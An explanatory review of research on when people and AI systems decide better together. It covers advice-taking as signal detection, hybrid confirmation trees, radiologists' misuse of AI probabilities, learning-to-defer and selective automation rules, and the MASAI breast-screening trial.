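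Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this for the two experiments. It assumes that people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and that people never changed an answer they shared with it. In 100 bird pictures, either the person or the AI, but not both, would be right on about 36. To score 90 overall, people must have chosen the right answer on 31 of those, compared with 22 if they had always kept their own answers. In 100 hotel reviews, only one of the two would be right on about 48, and people chose correctly on 29 of those, compared with 33 if they had always followed the AI.

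### Newer AI systems

The AI systems in the 2024 analysis are now old. Many were simple statistical models, and 65 of the 370 effect sizes came from experiments in which researchers only simulated an AI. People and AI working together also did better in later experiments. Their average effect size, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues thought that researchers might have become better at designing studies in which the two together could outperform either alone.

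That improvement did not carry over to experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Excluding eight experiments with unusually extreme results reduces the loss to 0.20.

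AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting their numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which is enough to catch frequent errors but not rare ones. They also excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, which delays the inclusion of experiments on the latest models. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

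### Experiments that let people learn

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people little chance to learn which cases the AI was reliable on. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers during the main task. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand.

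| Conditions | Against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explained its answers, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explained its answers, feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest difference was among experiments in which the AI explained its answers, which showed a loss when people never learned whether the AI had been right and an apparent gain when they did. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people check whether a plausible explanation indicates a correct answer. But only 24 effect sizes came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and both intervals for feedback include zero.

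No experiment compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else may explain the difference. One paper, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, contributed 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback. They deliberately made the AI about as accurate as the participants, which makes a joint gain easier to achieve than when the AI is far more accurate. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, adding one other feature of the experiments each time, and the estimated effect of feedback was always in the same direction. That makes feedback a more plausible explanation, but it can't replace an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive feedback.

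### Separating two sources of loss

Guo and colleagues' method measures how much following the AI at the wrong rate lowers performance, and how much following it in the wrong cases does. An average score can't distinguish between these two mistakes.

To their floor (the better of the two alone) and their ceiling (the best attainable score), they add an intermediate score, which is the best that someone could do while following the AI exactly as often as the real participant did. Write $R_0$ for the floor, $R$ for the ceiling, $R_m$ for the intermediate score and $B$ for the participant's actual score. The two losses are

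$$\text{Reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0},\qquad \text{Discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}.$$

The denominator of each fraction is the most the pair could gain over whichever of the two does better alone, so both losses are multiples of that potential gain.

In the example of the 100 cases, the floor was 80 and the ceiling was 85. Reaching the ceiling required keeping one's own answer on the nine recognisable disagreements and following the AI on the other 21. Suppose someone instead follows the AI on only 14 of the 30 disagreements and scores 76.

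A person who follows the AI 14 times does best by choosing all 14 from the 21 cases where it is usually right. The AI is right in six of every seven of those cases, so the person can expect 12 correct answers from the 14. They can also expect one correct answer from the seven cases where they didn't follow the AI, and seven from the nine recognisable cases. Adding the 60 cases that the person and the AI both had right from the start gives 80, the intermediate score.

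This person scores nine points below the ceiling. They lose five points (85 − 80) by following the AI too rarely and four (80 − 76) by following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by the potential gain of five points gives a reliance loss of 1.0 and a discrimination loss of 0.8. Even if this person chose perfectly which cases to follow the AI in, they would only match the AI's own score at their current rate of following, so they have to follow it more often to achieve a joint gain.

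Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In the one by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school entrance test questions with an AI's help. They did better than people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to be more sceptical would have helped little.

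In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could hardly do better than always follow it. The experiment therefore couldn't show much about whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

In the last experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The two groups had scored about the same, so comparing only their scores would not have revealed these differences.

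The ceiling is the hardest part to estimate. If every case is unique, a computer can find a pattern that fits all the past disagreements but would fail on new ones, which makes the estimated ceiling too high. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculated a more cautious ceiling by grouping similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions. Their method covers only decisions where the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, not estimates that fall between the two. It also can't show whether people who follow the AI in the wrong cases are misjudging the AI or themselves.

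### How people settled disagreements in ten datasets

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined disagreements on a larger scale. Their ten datasets contain over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks were diagnosing skin cancer (two datasets) and lesions in colonoscopy videos (two), judging whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and spotting fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos and false headlines. In the remaining dataset, people predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. The colonoscopy data come from the endoscopists studied by Reverberi and colleagues.

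The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. In 21 per cent of all cases it was right and disagreed with the person's own answer, and people then switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time. In another 13 per cent of all cases it was wrong and disagreed with the person's answer, and people kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time.

People therefore made the better choice much more often when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in most of the disagreements. In 100 cases, people and the AI disagree on about 34, of which the AI gets 21 right and 13 wrong. People correctly accept the AI's answer in 0.34 × 21 = 7.1 of these cases and correctly reject it in 0.80 × 13 = 10.4, for a total of 17.5 correct choices. The table compares this total with the results of other ways of settling the same disagreements.

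| Way of settling the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep one's own answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Flip a coin | 10.5 | 6.5 | 17 |
| People given the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Always follow the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Second person who has not seen the AI's answer | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |

People settled barely half of the disagreements correctly, about as many as a coin toss would. Always following the AI would have settled 62 per cent correctly and raised overall accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. People did show some skill in choosing when to switch to the AI's answer. They switched in 29 per cent of disagreements, and switching that often at random would have settled only about 15 correctly.

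These averages cover very different groups. The endoscopists, for example, accepted most of the AI's corrections. The figures of 34 and 80 per cent are also approximate, because in four of the datasets the researchers had to infer how often people switched by comparing those who saw the AI's answer with others who didn't.

### A signal detection model of taking advice

Berger and colleagues explain these choices with signal detection theory, a standard account of how people tell a real signal from noise. The signal here is correct advice. When the AI contradicts people, the *hit rate* is how often they follow it if it is right, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often they follow it if it is wrong. In the ten datasets, the hit rate, which is the same as RAIR, was 34 per cent. The false-alarm rate, which is 100 per cent minus RSR, was 20 per cent.

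The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how trustworthy it is. Correct advice seems more trustworthy on average, but some wrong advice looks convincing and some correct advice looks doubtful. The person sets a threshold and follows any advice that seems trustworthy enough to pass it.

Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong advice make. *Response bias*, written $c$, is a general tendency to accept or reject AI advice whatever its quality, and it corresponds to how high the threshold is. A positive value means that the person tends to reject advice. The two are calculated as

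$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate})+z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right],$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so $z$ of 50 per cent is 0.

For the ten datasets combined, $z$ is −0.41 for the hit rate and −0.84 for the false-alarm rate, which gives a discrimination of 0.43 and a response bias of 0.63. People were only slightly able to tell correct advice from wrong advice, and they were reluctant to accept either.

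In the model, people would also do better by changing only their threshold. With no bias in either direction and the same discrimination, they would settle about 19.9 of the 34 disagreements correctly instead of 17.5. The best threshold would be lower still, because the AI is right in most disagreements. At that threshold, they would follow the AI in 87 per cent of disagreements and settle 21.5 correctly, only half a case more than by always following it. If their discrimination were 1.0 instead of 0.43, they would settle about 24 correctly at the best threshold. Following the AI more often would therefore recover most of what people lose, but they would need better discrimination to do much better than the AI.

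The best remedy differs from task to task. In the hotel-review dataset, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people alone 51 per cent, so people would have done much better by accepting more of its advice. On the book reviews, people were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People had almost no bias there, so they could have done much better only by improving their discrimination between good and bad advice.

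Berger and colleagues also compared more and less accurate people doing the same task and found no systematic difference in how they used advice. The less accurate people had more to gain from following the AI, but they didn't follow it more readily. The suggestion that people who are good at a task know better when to trust the AI may therefore explain differences between tasks, such as those involving birds and hotel reviews, without applying to individuals doing the same task.

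### An independent second person

If people are poor at judging advice, one solution is to have them answer without seeing it. In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, which Cabitza and colleagues tested on clinical images, neither of two people sees the AI's answer, and the second decides the case whenever the first disagrees with the AI. Because nobody has to judge whether the AI is right, people only need to be good at the task itself.

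Suppose that each person is right with probability $p$ and the AI with probability $a$, and that all their mistakes are unrelated. The tree's accuracy is then

$$pa+p(1-a)p+(1-p)ap.$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, the tree is right 83 per cent of the time. A person who took the AI's advice at the average hit and false-alarm rates above would be right only 75 per cent of the time.

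Rearranging the formula gives a simple test of when the tree beats the AI alone:

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Each fraction is the odds of being right. A person who is right 75 per cent of the time has odds of three to one. Squaring those odds gives nine to one, or 90 per cent accuracy, so the tree beats any AI that is less than 90 per cent accurate. For a person who is right 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to one, and the tree loses to any AI that is more than 69 per cent accurate. The tree beats one person working alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

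Berger and colleagues calculated how the tree would have performed, using answers people had given before seeing AI advice or without it. The tree was more accurate than people with advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.45 points, with an interval from 3.73 to 5.27. For beer reviews, the difference was too small to matter.

In the table of disagreements, a tiebreaker settles about 21 of the 34 correctly, the same as always following the AI. So on average, always following the AI could also have produced most of the tree's advantage over advice. The tree does better than deference where people are at least as accurate as the AI, and it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which of the two is better.

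The tree required a second person's judgement in some cases, from 20 per cent for expert endoscopists to 49 per cent for hotel reviews. On average, this added about 34 judgements per 100 cases, or roughly eight for each additional correct answer. The extra work may be worthwhile for cancer but excessive for beer reviews. An organisation that already uses panels would save work. In six datasets, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, found that the tree needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements than a majority vote of three people and was up to ten percentage points more accurate.

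The tree's accuracy also depends on who breaks the tie. In the datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice, the tree did worse than advice by 1 to 3 points when the second person was among the least accurate third. A tiebreaker from the most accurate third raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points, depending on how accurate the first person was. Since most cases never reach the second person, a hospital could reserve its most experienced doctors for that role.

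The tree fails when people are much less accurate than the AI. For the hotel reviews, the formula predicts an accuracy of 69 per cent, 18 percentage points below the AI's, because the tiebreakers are little more accurate than chance. In one version of that experiment, participants who saw the AI's answer and its overall accuracy scored six points higher than the tree.

It also loses much of its advantage when people and the AI make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, tiebreakers would be right equally often whether or not the AI was. In the ten datasets, tiebreakers were right in 71 per cent of the disagreements where the AI was right but only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong, so the cases the AI got wrong were probably hard for people too. The overlap seems to be smaller in some kinds of diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate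 medical diagnoses* describes a study in which people often knew the diagnosis when the AI got it wrong, and adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians made the group substantially more accurate.

When the AI was wrong, the tree was 12 points less accurate than people with advice, who more often kept their own correct answers. The gain in the other cases outweighed this loss because the AI was usually right, but it might not if the AI's errors were especially dangerous. The test also used recorded answers, so no tiebreaker knew that a colleague and an AI had already disagreed. A doctor who receives only disputed cases would know this and might judge them differently.

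## Radiologists, fact-checkers and rules that assign cases

In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, when people disagreed with an AI, they chose between its answer and their own about as well as a coin toss would have. Yes-or-no answers reveal little about how people combine the AI's prediction with their own, so for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists for probabilities. They found that the radiologists made two separate errors, and concluded that a hospital would often do better to decide in advance whether the radiologist or the AI should handle a case.

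### The chest X-ray experiment

The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford. Radiologists saw each patient's chest X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible finding, they gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, which let the researchers see how its predictions changed their estimates.

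The AI, CheXpert, gives a probability for each finding. Its developers trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays. The radiologists knew that it does not use the clinical history. Before starting, they read about its past performance and saw 50 examples of its output. In a survey at the end, only 16 per cent said they thought it was inaccurate.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case. The researchers counted a finding as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of experts, who could still be wrong. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

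The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent. But their estimates were no more accurate on average, and they took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

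Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled out a finding.

### Two errors in combining predictions

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' estimates with a modified version of Bayes' rule. In its usual form, the rule multiplies the odds a person starts with by a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often the new evidence occurs when the finding is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each part can then have its own weight:

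$$\log(\text{final odds})=d\,\log(\text{own odds})+b\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction}).$$

An ideal decision-maker would set both weights to 1 ($b=d=1$). In the version that fitted the data best, the radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI's prediction *automation neglect*.

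The AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate because of a second error, *signal dependence neglect*. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Underweighting can't explain the harm, because someone who adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but too little, still ends up closer to the right answer than if they hadn't adjusted it.

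Suppose that 20 per cent of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of one to four, and that a certain shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. A radiologist who sees the shadow multiplies the odds by four, making them even, and estimates a probability of 50 per cent. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 50 per cent. If its prediction reflects nothing else, it adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 50 per cent. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds by four again to reach four to one, or 80 per cent.

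The same error can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a 30 per cent probability of pneumonia because it has used everything the radiologist noticed, plus a detail that makes pneumonia less likely. The radiologist should then lower their estimate from 50 to 30 per cent. But 30 per cent is higher than the 20 per cent that applies to patients in general, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent takes it as evidence for pneumonia and goes up to 63 per cent. The real radiologists did something similar. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 per cent, they raised their estimates on average after seeing it, whereas an ideal decision-maker would have lowered them.

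The researchers sorted the readings by how treating the AI as independent would change the estimate. In the table, error is the difference between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than justified | 25% | −9.5 points |
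| Right direction, but further than justified | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost nothing, which matches the lack of an average gain.

The first error also makes the second less harmful. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI's prediction, the radiologist who counts the shadow twice would raise their estimate from 50 per cent to about 59 per cent, instead of 80. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their estimates worse if they aren't also taught how its evidence overlaps with theirs.

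The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. The fit doesn't show whether the radiologists' mistake was in their mental model of the AI or in how they reasoned from it. They lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that fear of being sued makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it.

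### Deciding in advance who handles each case

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's predictions with their own, a hospital can avoid asking them to. For each value of the AI's prediction, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether it would be best to use the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction. They weighed the cost of diagnostic mistakes against the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 a patient.

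For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should handle almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to about half, and read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division would reduce the cost of mistakes and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having radiologists read every case alone. With ideal decision-makers, the AI would still handle some cases alone, but people would see its prediction on all the others.

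The AI's predictions are better than most radiologists' own, so withholding them makes sense only while radiologists misuse them. The radiologists in the experiment had only a short introduction to the AI, and we can't tell from the experiment whether months of practice would have corrected their errors.

### Learning to defer

The X-ray researchers took an existing AI and worked out afterwards which cases it should handle. In *learning to defer*, a method from computer science, developers train an AI from the start to work alongside a particular person or group. One part, the *classifier*, gives an answer. Another part, the *rejector*, decides whether to use that answer or leave the case to a person. Write $u$ for the data the system has about a case, $a(u)$ for the classifier's answer, $h$ for the person's and $y$ for the truth. The rejector $r(u)$ is 1 when the person gets the case and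 0 when the AI keeps it. Training looks for the classifier and rejector that together minimise the expected loss

$$E\big[(1-r(u))\,L(a(u),y)+r(u)\,L(h,y)\big].$$

The classifier's mistakes count only on the cases it keeps, so training doesn't need to make it good at cases that the person will handle. Developers who train the classifier first, to be as accurate as possible on all cases, lose this advantage. Suppose there are 60 common cases and 40 rare ones, and a small classifier can learn to handle only one kind well.

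| | 60 common cases | 40 rare cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 60% | 81 |
| Classifier that learns the common cases | 90% | 50% | 74 |
| Classifier that learns the rare cases | 50% | 90% | 66 |

Trained alone, the classifier learns the common cases because that gives it the higher total. But the person is better than this classifier at both common and rare cases, so the best rejector sends every case to the person, and the pair gets 81 right. Joint training would choose the classifier that learns the rare cases, even though it gets fewer right on its own. The person would then handle the common cases and get 57 right, and the AI would handle the rare ones and get 36 right, for a total of 93.

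A rejector trained without accounting for the person's accuracy can also fail. If it sends the person every case on which the AI is unsure, some of those will be cases on which the person does even worse than the AI.

The rejector makes a yes-or-no choice, so the expected loss is hard to minimise with standard training methods. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag proposed treating "leave it to the person" as one more possible answer. Training then rewards that answer on examples where the person was right. The method requires a record of the person's answers to many of the training cases.

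In the question-answering experiment, the rejector was a model of the person's own decision to accept the AI's answer. In learning to defer, software makes that decision, and "defer" has the opposite meaning because the system defers to the person. Software can use thousands of past cases to estimate where the person and the AI each fail, which people rarely get the chance to learn. But a person can notice things about the current case that the software has no data on.

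### The fact-checking experiment

The formula for learning to defer takes the person's answers as fixed. But people may behave differently when they know a rule has sent them only the hard cases, or when they see the AI is confident. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a method that accounts for such changes and tested it on people working under the resulting rules.

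Their participants, recruited online, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65 per cent of the statements were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI, GPT-4o, was a leading language model in 2024 and had no internet access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities against the database's answers.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's probability, $x$. The researchers used their answers to estimate one curve, $V(x)$, which is the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing $x$. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability $x$ when it answered "true" and $1-x$ when it answered "false". The best rule therefore lets the AI decide whenever

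$$V(x)<\max\{x,1-x\}.$$

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | Person who sees the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People added most when the AI was unsure, but they would have done better to copy it when it was confident. The two were equally accurate when the AI's prediction was about 33 or 69 per cent, so the best rule is to have people judge the statements between those limits and let the AI decide the rest. The researchers call this *selective automation*.

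The same curve can predict how accurate people would be with less information. If they learned only that 65 per cent of all the statements were true, $V(0.65)$ predicts that they would be right 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 73 per cent when they see the AI's probability for each statement. Such predictions are valid only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see and nothing else about the AI's information. Under that assumption, the researchers could compare a huge number of possible rules without testing each one in an experiment.

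In the second stage, another 2,000 people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. For statements that a rule assigned to the AI, the researchers calculated accuracy from the AI's probabilities.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 72.5% |
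| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

The best rule achieved complementarity, beating people alone by six percentage points and the AI alone by 1.6. Almost all of the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. On the statements left to them, people did only 0.2 points better with the AI's probability than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But if people have to make every decision, showing them the AI's probability is worthwhile, because it raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. The radiologists had no such gain on average.

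The predictions from the first stage were all within about 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than the curve predicted. Statements that were easy for the AI were probably a little easier for people too, so the method's main assumption held only approximately.

### Overconfidence and effort

The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, but unlike the radiologists, they did so because they were far too confident in that evidence. In the formula used for the radiologists, both weights should have been close to one. The fact-checkers gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.8, which was about right, and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Of the statements that people rated as certainly false, 29 per cent were true.

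Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that people who saw the AI's probability would have been 2.2 points more accurate if they had used both sources of evidence perfectly. Correcting only their overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, while correcting only their view of the AI would have added 0.1. More evidence of the AI's accuracy would therefore have done little to help these people, who instead needed to learn how often they were wrong when they felt certain.

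The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The two experiments also differed in task, AI and method of analysis, so this explanation is only a guess.

People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave even odds. Some of this reduction is sensible, since further checking is less likely to change the answer. The reduced effort did little harm overall, although people's own evidence became slightly less reliable on statements that the AI rated as probably false. Selective automation avoids the problem by giving people only the statements on which their effort matters most.

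Because GPT-4o is now an old model, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recalculated the best rule for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it access to the web. Sol was right on 86.4 per cent of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best rule would leave 14 per cent of them to people, compared with 46 per cent for GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy to only 86.7 per cent. People deciding every case with Sol's help would be right on 83 per cent. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4 per cent, because when the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database.

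### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that tested a rule of this kind on real patients. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to a system in which an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram.

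The AI, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but Hernström and colleagues told the radiologists to read the images before displaying the marks. If a mammogram was among the riskiest 1 per cent, the radiologists were to recall the woman for further tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

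*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up. Its main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
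|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

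AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and without a significant rise in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reported 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but that difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate had not risen by 20 per cent or more, and it did, since the confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise.

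The higher sensitivity also comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If all of them would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Many would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is evidence against much overdiagnosis.

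Dividing up the readings can explain why the radiologists had less work, but not why they found more cancers. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard group, so no mammogram in the AI group received more readings than it would have otherwise. The extra detections must have come from the scores, the marks and the recall instruction, or from radiologists looking harder at mammograms they knew to be high-risk. This is a better result for AI advice than the one in the chest X-ray experiment. The Swedish radiologists received marks on the image as well as probabilities, and most of them read more than 5,000 mammograms a year.

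Other trials divided the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which each mammogram always went to one radiologist, and AI support raised cancer detection by 14 per cent. That fits the view that the AI's advice itself can help. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did.

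MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists in south-west Sweden, so other places may not get the same results. England began a larger trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Many Swedish regions already use AI-supported screening.

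### Errors that assignment leaves in place

A rule that relies on the AI's confidence can't catch the AI's confident mistakes. Of the statements that a well-calibrated AI fact-checker rates as 90 per cent likely to be true, one in ten is false. Selective automation accepts them all, including the false ones, because people who saw the same rating would reject more true statements than false ones and so make more mistakes overall.

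In cancer screening, those mistakes may be too serious to decide on an average alone. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) estimated what would happen if no radiologist read mammograms with AI scores of 1 to 5. In its sample of past cases, which contained an unusually high share of cancers, this would have removed 54 per cent of the reading and 39 per cent of the false alarms. It would also have missed 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found. Another 74 women with low scores later developed interval cancers, which radiologists had also missed when they read the mammograms. MASAI had a radiologist read every mammogram. That radiologist could catch a cancer that the AI had scored as low-risk, although a low score may also make the radiologist less watchful.

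When both the AI and the radiologist miss a cancer on a mammogram, a different kind of test may help more than another reading. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI identified women at high risk despite clear mammograms. Those who had an additional MRI scan were less than a fifth as likely to have a cancer that screening failed to detect early.

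If nobody checks the statements or scans that the AI decides, the organisation also can't tell whether people would now do better on them, or whether the AI's probabilities have become less accurate as the population changes. Sending a small random sample of these cases to people would provide evidence on both questions.

A rule that assigns cases by the AI's confidence can also miss broken-leg cases, in which a person knows an important fact that the AI wasn't given. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be pus from pneumonia or blood from a tumour, and a tumour is more likely if the patient has no persistent cough. CheXpert's input doesn't include the note about the cough. If its confidence is high enough for the rule to let it decide alone, nobody who has read the note takes part in the decision.

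The person could instead record what they know before the software assigns the case. This would have added almost nothing in the fact-checking experiment, since an ideal combination of people's answers and the AI's probabilities scored 75.3 per cent and the best rule scored 74.9. But the fact-checkers had little information that the AI lacked. Radiologists have the clinical history, which improved their accuracy although the AI's predictions did not.

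## Used-car buyers, quiz teams and the signals that accompany advice

Even a good rule for assigning cases leaves many to people, and in most workplaces people still decide every case. Designers therefore often show extra information, such as an explanation or a confidence score, to help people judge the AI's answer.

In the signal detection model, such a signal may improve discrimination, so that people follow more of the AI's correct advice without following more of its wrong advice. It may instead only shift their response bias, so that they follow more of both, which can also raise accuracy if they were overriding the AI too often.

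### Early hopes for explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, and explanations didn't add to the gain from combining the two. Explanations had improved results in earlier studies, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best team. Researchers had hoped explanations would let people check an AI's reasoning and reject its advice when the reasoning was bad, but in those earlier studies an explanation could help simply by persuading people to accept more advice.

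In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) proposed that people over-rely on AI because they rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. They tested *cognitive forcing functions*, interface features that make people think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. The study recruited 200 people, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

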